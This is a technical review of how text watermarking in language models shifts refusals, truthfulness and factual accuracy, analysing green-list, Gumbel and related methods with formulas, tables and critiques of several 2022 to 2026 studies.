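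A signal can also be strong where the final answer doesn't depend on it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In all five model setups, a linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong.

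Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. Two of their methods, asking the model to check again and regenerating the previous step, broke correct solutions about as often as they fixed wrong ones. Their best method sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed four solutions and broke none, but four is too few to support a firm conclusion.

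Finding the cause requires changing the token and resampling. The jump at "Mia" in Bigelow and colleagues' study supports the idea that the start of a name can be decisive, but a search for exact answer tokens would have missed the jumps they found at punctuation.

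## How watermarking shifts refusals and truthfulness

A watermark changes word probabilities at almost every position in a response, whether the words there are a refusal such as "I cannot", a date or a filler word such as "however". Watermarking is therefore a good test of whether an untargeted disturbance can change refusals and factual claims, although measuring the total damage doesn't show where in the response it occurred.

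### The green-list method

The watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues adds three steps before the model draws each token:

1. A program hashes the previous token, which means turning it into a random-looking but repeatable number, and uses the result to start a random generator. Some versions hash the last h tokens together.
2. The generator picks a fixed share γ of the vocabulary as the green list. All other tokens form the red list.
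3. The program adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token.

If P is the total probability of the green tokens before the bonus, a green token's new probability is

p′ᵢ = pᵢ e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)P)

For a red token, the formula is the same but without e^δ in the numerator. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and δ is 2. If the probability is spread over many tokens, green tokens have about 25% of it, and the bonus raises this to 71%.

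Detecting the watermark takes only the text and the hash function. A program rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. For G green tokens out of N,

z-score = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance predicts. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, 28 of 36 tokens were green where chance predicts 9, for a z-score above 7. A threshold of 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

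They also had OPT-1.3B, an early open model, write 200-token continuations with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2. On average, 159.5 tokens were green instead of 100, so the watermark moved about 30 percentage points of probability to green tokens at the average position. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, and those it missed mostly had low entropy, such as memorized passages. The detectable signal comes only from places where the watermark shifts probabilities, so a stronger signal always requires larger shifts somewhere.

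### The Gumbel method

The Gumbel watermark, a design by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has no lists and no bonus. A program hashes the last h tokens together with a secret key and derives a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The next token is the one with the highest value of

ln pᵢ − ln(−ln rᵢ)

This is the Gumbel-max draw with repeatable numbers in place of random ones. The token with the highest value is the one with the smallest −ln rᵢ / pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniform, this quantity behaves like an exponential waiting time with rate pᵢ. Among independent waiting times, token i's is the shortest with probability pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, which equals pᵢ, so the draw preserves the model's probabilities.

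The detection score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over the tokens in the text. In unwatermarked text each term averages 1, so N tokens score about N, with a standard deviation of √N. Watermarked text scores higher because the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1.5 on average, and one with probability 1/4 adds 2.08. A token that was certain adds 1 on average, as in unwatermarked text. If all 200 tokens of a response had probability 1/2, the average score would be 300, seven standard deviations above the 200 expected for unwatermarked text.

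As long as the key stays the same, the same prompt always produces the same response.

### Lower truthfulness and opposite changes in refusals

Verma and colleagues applied both watermarks to Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, with GPT-4o Mini as the judge. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both watermarks lowered every model's score, and the green-list watermark lowered it more. Truthfulness also fell on questions with many possible true answers, such as which animals can add numbers as well as humans.

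The refusal tests used 3,819 harmful prompts from five collections and 680 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. The table shows how the watermarks changed the results.

| Model | Over-refusal, green-list | Over-refusal, Gumbel | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | Fell |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% green-list, +3.9% Gumbel |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Rose |
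| Mistral-7B | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Rose |

Verma and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but they are probably percentage points. On 680 prompts, a rise of 14.2 points would be about 97 extra refusals, close to the figure of about 100 that the researchers read off their chart of these changes in an appendix. A rise of 43.5 points would be about 296 extra refusals.

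The change in Phi-3-Mini is called guard amplification, and the change in the other three models is called guard attenuation. In signal detection terms, Phi-3-Mini became more likely to refuse requests of every kind, and Qwen2-7B became less likely to. In the other models, unsafe responses rose sharply in some categories of harm, with up to about 200 more on economic harm and 75 more on malware.

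Stronger watermarks also did more damage. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a response, fell steadily as the watermark strength δ increased. The gap between watermarked and unwatermarked scores also widened at higher temperatures and was appreciable above 0.6.

### Larger models

Larger models were not reliably protected. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe responses with either watermark, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious with the green-list watermark. According to one chart's caption, unsafe responses rose in all three models. If that is right, Qwen2.5-14B got worse on both harmful and harmless requests, and a change in how readily it refuses can't explain both.

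Truthfulness held up better. It fell substantially in Mistral-Small-24B but barely changed in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B, so the finding that every model became less truthful holds only for the four smaller ones. Larger margins between true and false answers could explain the stability of those two models, because a bonus of 2 would then change fewer answers, but Verma and colleagues didn't measure margins.

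In a comparison of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the green-list watermark led to fewer unsafe responses as size increased, while the Gumbel watermark led to more. At the larger sizes, the green-list watermark also reduced over-refusal without a matching rise in unsafe responses. A handful of models from one family is too few to establish a trend, particularly when unsafe responses changed in opposite directions under the two watermarks.

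### Why perplexity misses the damage

Verma and colleagues generated several watermarked responses to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, a standard measure of fluency. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens in a response, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so a low value means the text was predictable to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting responses this way didn't improve reward scores with the green-list watermark and barely improved them with the Gumbel one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the improvement was modest and soon leveled off.

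Averaging over all the tokens in a response explains much of this. In a 300-token response, replacing one token that had a probability of 99% with one that had 1% adds 4.6 to the sum of −ln p but raises perplexity by only 1.5%. That one replacement could turn a refusal into compliance, and ordinary variation in the other 299 tokens would easily hide the rise in perplexity.

Choosing responses by perplexity can also favor refusals for the wrong reason. It made Phi-3-Mini safer, as well as Qwen2-7B with the green-list watermark, but both models also refused harmless requests more often. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that refusals have low entropy.

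Verma and colleagues write in the 2026 journal version that the effects persist after controlling for perplexity. Their control was to pick the most fluent of several responses, which is weak. Comparing watermarked and unwatermarked responses of equal perplexity would be stricter.

### Do refusal words land on the wrong list?

Verma and colleagues argue that refusals change because the words a refusal needs can fall on the red list by chance, which makes compliant wording more likely. They didn't record which list those words were on, so this is only a possible explanation.

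The researchers illustrate lost refusals with five pairs of responses, and each pair differs from the first word. When asked for a tutorial on hacking into a government database, Llama-3.1-8B began "I can't provide instructions" without the watermark and "This tutorial explores" with it. These examples are consistent with the watermark causing the loss early in the response, but the researchers chose them, and two unwatermarked responses drawn at temperature 1.0 could also begin differently.

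The argument is incomplete, because a refusal word is as likely to gain an advantage over its main rival as to lose one. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, there is a 19% chance that the refusal word is red and its rival green, and a 19% chance of the reverse. The rest of the time, both are on the same list and their relative odds don't change. If every prompt had its own random lists, these effects would partly cancel. The remaining effect would pull probabilities toward 50%, causing both more unsafe responses and more over-refusal in the same model. It wouldn't make one model more likely to refuse and another less likely.

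Shared green lists could shift refusals in a consistent direction. The hash depends only on the last few tokens, and in a chat model the text just before the response is a fixed marker that opens the model's turn. If the hash covers no more than that marker, every prompt has the same green list at the first token of the response. Responses that begin with the same token then share a green list at the second token too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a repeated phrase always gets the same score, so if the hash covers one token, "cannot" after "I" is either always green or always red. Because refusals often use stock openings, that one chance assignment creates a bias across thousands of prompts.

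The table shows the size of the effect for two borderline requests, assuming two candidate tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance. δ is 2, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green.

| Lists at the decisive token | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 60% | 10% |
| Refusal word green, rival red | 92% | 45% |
| Refusal word red, rival green | 17% | 1% |
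| Fresh random lists, average | 58% | 15% |

The second row resembles Phi-3-Mini and the third resembles Qwen2-7B. Models also split text into tokens differently, so one key can favor refusals in one model and compliance in another. Verma and colleagues do not report the hash width or the number of keys, so it is unclear whether their prompts shared lists in this way.

The Gumbel watermark, which caused the larger change in Phi-3-Mini, has no red list, but an unusually high or low r for a refusal word could have the same effect.

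Two experiments would test this explanation. The first would repeat the test with many keys and record whether each refusal word and its rivals are on the green or red list. If the explanation is right, refusal rates should be high with keys that make the refusal words green and low with keys that make them red. The second would leave the first few tokens unwatermarked and watermark the rest. If most of the change in refusals disappears, watermarking the opening caused most of it.

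### Losses from a watermark that preserves probabilities

Averaged over fresh keys, the Gumbel watermark gives every token exactly the same probability as the original model does, so the total loss should be zero. Verma and colleagues nonetheless found lower truthfulness in all four smaller models and large changes in refusals.

Using a single key may explain the changes in refusals. With two candidate tokens, the Gumbel rule amounts to drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and choosing the refusal word if its probability exceeds the threshold. Each prompt gets its own threshold when the keys are fresh, but all prompts share one when the key and the preceding tokens are the same.

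Suppose a model has a 10% chance of refusing each of 45% of the harmless requests and never refuses the others. Ordinary sampling produces an over-refusal rate of 4.5%. With watermarking, one key in ten sets the shared threshold below 0.1, and the model then refuses all of the borderline requests, for a rate of 45%. For the other nine keys in ten, the threshold is above 0.1 and the rate is zero. The average over keys is still 4.5%, as the theory predicts, but no single key produces that rate. A single key can therefore cause a rise as large as Phi-3-Mini's without any average loss, and adding prompts to the test wouldn't reduce this kind of error.

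A company that deploys one secret key gets one random draw of the watermark's bias. If that key makes "cannot" less likely, the company's users get that bias even though the average across keys is zero.

Repeated text within a response is also a problem, because whenever the last h tokens recur, the numbers that decide the next token recur too, and the model is likely to make the same choice again. According to notes to the green-list code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, a repeated context violates the assumption that the random numbers are independent. Increasing h makes repeats rarer but makes the watermark easier to remove by paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, which corrects the detection score but doesn't change the generated text.

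The third possibility is that some of the results come from a watermark that doesn't preserve probabilities. Verma and colleagues needed varied responses for their remedy, so they modified the Gumbel method. It still computes the scores, but instead of taking the highest, it turns them into a new set of probabilities and draws from those:

qᵢ = pᵢ e^(gᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(gⱼ), where gᵢ = −ln(−ln rᵢ)

This adds a second layer of randomness. With two candidate tokens, and a as the odds p/(1 − p), the average probability of the first becomes

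a/(a − 1) − a ln a/(a − 1)²

A probability of 90% falls to 81.6%, which matches the figure in Verma and colleagues. By the same formula, 99% falls to 96.3% and 99.9% to 99.4%. The last change makes the unlikely token six times as likely. Over 300 positions with a probability of 99.9% each, the chance of at least one unlikely token rises from 26% to 83%. The modified method therefore works much like raising the temperature to between 1.3 and 1.5, and could well harm truthfulness by itself.

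Verma and colleagues don't specify which version of the method produced the losses they report before applying the remedy, and an earlier version of their paper gives a different formula for the modified method. Truthfulness fell in all four models, which suggests modified sampling or repeated contexts as the cause, since an arbitrary key should raise truthfulness about as often as it lowers it. Refusals changed in both directions, so the chance effect of a shared key is at least as plausible an explanation for them. Running the unmodified method with many keys would separate these causes, because its average over keys should match the unwatermarked rate.

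The green-list watermark poses no such puzzle, because its bonus changes the probabilities even on average.

### Drawing several responses and keeping one

Verma and colleagues' remedy is best-of-n sampling, which they call Alignment Resampling. The watermarked model writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The Gumbel watermark has to be modified for this because the original version would produce the same response every time.

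The expected gain follows from splitting the difference between the chosen response and an ordinary unwatermarked one into two parts. One is the loss ε that the watermark causes in the average score. The other is the gain from choosing the best of n. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

Net gain ≥ σ√(ln n) / √(π ln 2) − ε

The table compares the guaranteed gain from choosing with the exact expected gain for a normal distribution, both in units of σ.

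| Responses | Guaranteed gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.13 | 1.77 |

Two responses are enough to offset the watermark's effect if it lowers the average score by less than 0.56σ. Each further doubling of the number of responses adds less. The earlier version of the paper is wrong to describe the bound as tight for large n, because the exact gain approaches σ√(2 ln n), about twice the bound. At temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, the experimental scores closely followed the bound's lower curve, so real scores seem to have gained less from repeated draws than a normal distribution would predict.

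With four responses to choose from, all four smaller models were at least as truthful as without the watermark, and both unsafe responses and over-refusals fell. The larger models recovered nearly all their lost truthfulness. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with the green-list watermark over-refused slightly more. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two responses hardly affected detection. The share of watermarked texts that the detector missed went from 6.5% to 6.4% for the green-list method and from 2.5% to 3.3% for the Gumbel method. Choosing among responses requires generating at least twice as much text and running the reward model.

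The watermark can still do damage even when best-of-four sampling brings the watermarked model level with the unwatermarked one. Best-of-four sampling would improve the unwatermarked model as well, and if the scores vary equally in both models, the gap between them stays at ε for every n. Comparing best-of-four with the watermark against best-of-four without it would isolate the watermark's effect.

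The reward model scores whole responses regardless of where they failed, so nobody has to find the tokens that caused the failure. This is wasteful, though, because the model rewrites hundreds of tokens to replace what may be a single bad one. A recovery in the score also doesn't show where the damage was.

Position still matters if the responses share a red list. In the example where the refusal word is on that list, each response has a 17% chance of refusing the harmful request. Even if the reward model always picks a refusal when there is one, two responses raise the chance to 31% and four to 52%, still below the original 60%. Changing the key between responses would avoid this, but the detector would then have to check several keys.

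The remedy also depends on which differences the reward model can detect. It may easily distinguish a refusal from a hacking tutorial, but it has no sound basis for scoring May 12 above May 21 if it doesn't check the source document.

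## How errors build up before a fact is reached

The watermarking results so far are totals for whole responses, so they can't show where the damage happens. Ye and colleagues tried to locate it, and their results are the strongest evidence against looking only at a few decisive tokens. Even when a watermark leaves the tokens of a date or name alone, the earlier words it changed can make the model more likely to get that date or name wrong.

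### Questions with the answer in the prompt

Each test question came with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, so missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. The 1,000 questions were split equally among numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". Every passage held at least three facts of the same type, so it also contained wrong values that could be confused with the answer.

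The model answered each question once without a watermark and once with one, using the same sampling settings and the same schedule of random seeds. As before, the net loss is the share of answers that turned from true to false minus the share that turned from false to true. An answer counted as true if the passage supported it, but as false if it left out a required fact.

Stronger watermarks are easier to detect and do more damage, so Ye and colleagues compared watermarks at equal detectability. They adjusted each one's strength until its detector caught a chosen share of watermarked responses while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones. The table shows the net loss for Llama-3.1-8B.

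| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| DiPmark | 0.7% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| Gumbel | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

GumbelSoft adds a second random draw to the Gumbel method, much like Verma and colleagues' modified version. DiPmark changes the probabilities for any one key but preserves them on average across keys. The SynthID-style watermark imitates Google's, which chooses each token through a tournament between candidates. A sixth watermark, which skips low-entropy positions, caused a 15.0% loss at 90% detection. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, with green-list losses of 14.4% and 13.7% at the same detection rate.

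The losses for DiPmark and the Gumbel method are puzzling for the same reason as Verma and colleagues' Gumbel results. The losses could come from reused keys, repeated contexts or changes made to reach a chosen detection rate.

The net figures also understate how many answers changed. In a further test at 90% detection, the Unbiased Watermark method turned 7.1% of answers from true to false and 3.5% from false to true, so 10.6% of answers changed for a net loss of 3.6%. The reported 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 3.9% is too narrow, because with that many changes among 1,000 pairs the margin of error is about 2 points in either direction. Small differences between single figures could therefore be due to chance.

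Ye and colleagues emphasize that watermarked text can stay fluent while a fact changes. In one example, the SynthID-style watermark turned the legal case "Doe v. Smith" into "Doe v. Smithson", and the response with the error had the lower perplexity. The green-list watermark at 90% detection made responses much less fluent on average, raising perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98, which is equivalent to lowering the typical token probability from 69% to 8%. One of the printed responses begins "Fasting glucrose range for this particular patient". Perplexity without a watermark was presumably low because the model was mostly copying from the passage, and such predictable text has few places for a watermark.

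Some of the 12.9% loss may therefore come from incoherent text, but probably not most of it. DoLa, an existing method that compares predictions from different layers of the network, lowered perplexity to 2.84, but the loss was still 9.6%.

### From "meeting" to "May 21"

A watermark can change a token's score in two ways. Let z(y | prefix) be the original model's logit for token y, and b(y) the amount the watermark adds to it. Then

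New score − old score = b(y) + [z(y | watermarked prefix) − z(y | original prefix)]

The first term is the direct disturbance at the current token. The term in brackets is prefix drift, the change that would remain if the watermark stopped just before this token.

In Ye and colleagues' example of a meeting on May 12, the watermark first changes "meeting" to "session", which is harmless in itself. But the response then matches the passage less closely, and the logit of "May 12" falls. When the model reaches the date, the watermark happens to favor "May 21", and the wrong date overtakes the right one.

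Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the right date has a margin of 3 after the original prefix, the drift lowers it by 2, and the watermark adds 2 to the wrong date's logit. If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities are as follows.

| Prefix drift | Direct disturbance | Margin | Probability of the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 | 95% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 73% |
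| No | Yes | 1 | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | 27% |

Either effect alone lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, but together they lower it by 68. The effects add up in logits but not in probability, so neither has a fixed share of the damage. Removing either one would reduce the drop from 68 points to 22.

The choice between "meeting" and "session" in this example also has a stake. If the original model continued from each word, V would be 0.95 after "meeting" and 0.73 after "session", a stake of 0.22. The earlier loss formula therefore already includes prefix drift, as losses at ordinary words before the fact. A method that measured stakes only at names and dates would miss those losses.

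The equation can't show how large drift is in practice, because it holds by definition for any two prefixes. That takes an experiment.

### Removing one cause at a time

Ye and colleagues first protected names, dates, numbers and other factual tokens from the watermark. A program collects these tokens from the passage, and the watermark leaves their scores unchanged wherever they appear in the response. This removes some of the detectable signal, so the researchers readjusted the watermark's strength to restore the original detection rate.

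They then added a second method, which works on the model's attention to earlier tokens. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. Let α be the weight on the tokens in the passage that state the fact. Adding a constant λ to the raw attention scores of those tokens changes α in a single head to

α′ = α e^λ / (1 + (e^λ − 1)α)

This has the same form as the green-list formula. With λ = 0.5, for example, a weight of 10% becomes 15%. The researchers used separate data to choose values of λ that offset the drop in attention expected for a given watermark strength in the prefix and position of the fact in the response. The table shows the net loss for the green-list watermark in Llama-3.1-8B.

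| Method | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark alone | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Factual tokens protected | 1.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Factual tokens protected and attention restored | 0.6% | 0.9% | 6.3% |

At 90% detection, protecting the factual tokens removed about four fifths of the loss, and also restoring attention removed most of the rest. Adding attention restoration lowered the loss in all 54 combinations of watermark, model and detection rate, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

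The 12.9-point loss doesn't necessarily divide into 10.5 points from direct disturbance and 2.4 from drift, because some errors may need both causes. The 2.4 points cover at most the errors that drift causes alone, and the invented example suggests that errors needing both could be numerous. DeCoRe, an existing method that strengthens a model's use of supplied text, reduced the loss by 9.7 points, to 3.2, while the watermark still acted on the factual tokens. Protecting the factual tokens reduced it by 10.5. These reductions add up to 20.2 points, far more than the whole loss, as one would expect if many errors needed both a weakened link to the passage and a direct disturbance at the factual token.

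The remaining 2.4% may also include some direct disturbance, because the method protects particular tokens rather than whole positions. If the passage contains "12" but not "21", only the wrong date can get the green-list bonus. With half the vocabulary green, the wrong date would have the advantage half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under the ordinary watermark. The protection works better when the passage also contains the wrong date, which may be common here because every passage held several facts of the same type. Readjusting the strength can watermark ordinary words more heavily, which would increase drift.

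The further fall to 0.9% is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because extra attention to the evidence could also help an unwatermarked model. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that raising attention on the answer in a supplied text can make a model answer from that text instead of from memory. A fairer comparison would raise the unwatermarked model's attention to the evidence in the same way.

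### Why later facts suffer more

Measuring attention directly gives better evidence of drift. Ye and colleagues watermarked the ordinary words of each response but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was factual. With all six watermarks, the more detectable the watermark in the prefix was, the less the model attended to the evidence. Only the prefix could have caused the drop, because the watermark was off at the factual token.

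They also asked three questions about the same passage and moved one of them from first to second to third. With a watermark, the model's attention to the evidence for that question fell as the question moved later, but position mattered much less without one.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern under the green-list watermark. Protecting the factual tokens recovered about the same amount of accuracy at every point in the response, but the remaining loss grew with length and exceeded the amount recovered after about 70 tokens. If the main test followed the same pattern, fewer than a quarter of its facts must have come after the 70th token, because otherwise the remaining loss would have averaged more than 2.4%. Drift may therefore be a minor problem in a two-sentence answer but the main one in a long report.

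The prompt normally loses some attention as a response gets longer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that if attention is uniform, the prompt's share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the combined length of the prompt and response in tokens. A 300-token prompt would have 81% of the attention after 70 tokens of response and 50% after 300. The much smaller effect without a watermark suggests that this dilution explains only part of what Ye and colleagues measured.

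Attention to a fact can fall without lowering accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a four-digit code in a long text and asked five small models to retrieve it. Attention on the code explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained at most 8%. In one model, up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text did almost no harm, but a single statement giving a rival code did a great deal of harm.

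In that model, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the code fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual level, and then rose steeply. A threshold like this could explain why many small changes to a prefix seem harmless until the model suddenly gets a late fact wrong. The passages in the watermark test also contained competing values, which makes the comparison more relevant. But Liu only measured attention and didn't change it, so we can't conclude from this result that lost attention caused the errors.

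There is also evidence that a single early error rarely spreads. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies. They then falsified the first sentence, for example by giving Harrison Ford the wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly from 90.8% to 91.2% over all the later sentences.

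Zhao and colleagues found that 9.5% of facts were wrong in 500-word biographies, compared with 5.5% in 100-word ones. They attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it could reliably reproduce. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors in summaries of long documents concentrate near the end. Because accuracy can fall with length with or without a watermark, it is essential to compare watermarked responses with unwatermarked ones.

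The biographies are stronger evidence against snowballing than against drift. An actor's birthday has little bearing on which films the actor made, whereas a watermark keeps changing words until the response reaches the fact. The model also wrote the biographies from memory, so it had no supplied evidence to lose track of.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tried to stop early errors from compounding by penalizing risky candidate tokens at every step. On a benchmark of factual precision, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 47.1 to 67.2 but raised Mistral-7B's and Qwen2.5-7B's by less than a point each. Llama's gain could come from preventing individual errors as well as from stopping their spread.

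### New disease names in medical text

In medical text, a few changed words can do real harm. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, had Meditron-7B, a model trained on medical writing, continue health articles under four watermarks. A program then listed the disease names in each continuation that didn't appear in the dataset's original text. Depending on the watermark, the continuations contained 3.6 to 4.4 new names per 200 tokens. At about six tokens per name, these names took up 11–13% of the text.

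These counts don't show how much the watermarks contributed, because Hastuti and colleagues give no matching count for unwatermarked text. A continuation can mention diseases that the original article doesn't and still be true. In one example about a nerve in the foot, the unwatermarked continuation mentioned obesity and muscle-wasting diseases. The program also made mistakes, listing "®" and "ings" among the names it found.

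A second measure does use unwatermarked text for comparison. It counts a name as a hallucination if its meaning, as estimated by another language model, is too far from the reference. The hallucination rate rose by 0.6% with DiPmark, 1.8% with EXP-edit, 3.1% with the green-list method and 3.2% with a version of the green-list method that skips low-entropy positions. These increases are small, and they still depend on the reference text.

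Hastuti and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the responses, and they conclude that watermarks often harm factual accuracy more than coherence. Their averages don't support this for accuracy in the narrow sense, which fell by 11.1%, while coherence fell by 11.6% and relevance by 12.4%.

One printed example looks like an error building up. The prompt was about decongestants, and the only drug named in the unwatermarked continuation was pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant. The green-list version also included an antidepressant, amphetamine and several drugs that don't seem to exist, then moved on to back pain and sciatica. Once the text had become a list of drug names, more names were likely to follow, so one early change may have led to most of the others. Testing this would require undoing the first change and sampling again.

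### Randomness within a sentence

Errors can also build up within a single sentence. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) proposed that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Their example is "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Nothing is false up to "is", but after that only a few continuations are true.

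They designed factual-nucleus sampling around this idea. It is top-p sampling with a p that shrinks as the sentence goes on:

p_t = max(ω, p · r^(t−1))

Here t is the token's place in the sentence, r is the decay factor, and ω is a minimum for p that keeps some variety. p returns to its starting value at each full stop. If p starts at 0.9, with r at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, it falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the minimum at the twelfth.

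The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters that continued factual sentences. The error rate is the share of names in the text that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and diversity is based on the number of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations.

| Sampling method | Name errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
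| Shrinking p, no reset | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Shrinking p, reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Shrinking p, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The best evidence for the idea is that resetting to full randomness at the start of every sentence raised the error rate by only 0.4 points, so randomness in sentence openings seems to do little harm to factual accuracy. But most tokens in a sentence come after the opening, so reducing randomness later in the sentence could help just because it affects more tokens. A stricter test would reverse the schedule, starting each sentence with a small p and increasing it.

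The reset also distinguishes this effect from the drift that Ye and colleagues describe. A new sentence gives the model many true ways to continue, but the altered words of earlier sentences stay in the prefix.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, later tested factual-nucleus sampling on the open model Pythia-6.9B. It beat ordinary top-p sampling only at low-diversity settings. They note that the assumption about late errors may fail in some languages and in computer code. Their own method uses a small model to predict where errors are likely, and in one example it rated "New" at the start of a name as high risk. Position in the sentence may therefore matter mainly because names and dates often come late in English sentences.

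## Whether entropy finds the positions that matter

Position in a sentence is only a rough guide to where facts fall. Entropy looks like a better guide because a program can compute it at every token without knowing the right answer or generating extra text. An entropy gate lets an intervention act only where entropy is above a threshold. This protects a response if the positions below the threshold are the ones where changing a token would do the most damage.

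### The case for a gate

An entropy gate skips the intervention at tokens the model is nearly sure of, including famous names, the later parts of a surname and the stock phrases that open most refusals. How much this helps depends on the intervention. If a watermark adds 2 to the logits of a random half of the vocabulary, the right token in a 99-to-1 choice loses only 1.3 percentage points of probability on average, so a gate prevents little damage. It prevents far more when the intervention is a token ban or a high temperature.

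A watermark also loses little detectability by skipping nearly certain tokens. The model writes these tokens whether or not they are on the green list, so they provide almost no evidence of a watermark and add noise to the detector's count. SWEET, a green-list watermark designed for computer code, adds its bonus only where entropy exceeds a threshold, and its detector counts only those positions.

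Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, calculated how much this helps detection. They considered 200 tokens of very predictable text, with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2. Their measure of uncertainty was spike entropy:

S = Σᵥ pᵥ / (1 + τpᵥ)

Here τ is a constant, and S is lowest when one token is certain. With a threshold of 0.695, SWEET counts only 24 of the 200 tokens. Over all 200, a watermarked text should average about 107 green tokens, compared with 100 by chance, for a z-score of 1.0. Over the 24, it should average 17.5, compared with 12 by chance, for a z-score of 2.2. With a z-score cutoff of 2, the ordinary detector, which counts all 200, misses 84.1% of such texts, and SWEET misses 41.7%.

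Lu and colleagues object that SWEET treats all tokens above the threshold alike, and that someone has to set the threshold by hand from samples of human-written code. Their own detector gives each token a weight W that grows with its spike entropy:

z-score = (Σ W over green tokens − γ Σ W) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W²)

By the same calculation, it misses 33.4%. This method changes only the detector, so the watermark still acts on every token and facts aren't directly protected. But a better detector would let a developer use a weaker watermark without making it harder to detect.

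### Facts above the threshold

Ye and colleagues compared watermarks, including SWEET, at equal detectability. The table shows the net loss of true answers at 90% detection, with and without their separate protection for factual tokens.

| Model | Green-list | SWEET | Green-list, facts protected | SWEET, facts protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 15.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4% | 15.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
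| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.7% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Without the extra protection, SWEET did worse than the ungated watermark for all three models at all three detection rates. The gaps at 90% detection are only 1 to 2 points, about the sampling error of a single comparison, but there is no sign that the gate preserved facts. Hastuti and colleagues also found almost the same rise in hallucinated disease names in medical text with and without a gate.

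Ye and colleagues attribute the result to the entropy of the factual tokens, many of which they say are above SWEET's threshold of 0.695. A number, name or date can have several plausible alternatives even when the supplied passage supports only one. The evidence for "many" is thin because they plot the average entropy for each of four kinds of fact and don't report the share of tokens above the threshold. A few very uncertain tokens could raise an average above the threshold even if most were below it.

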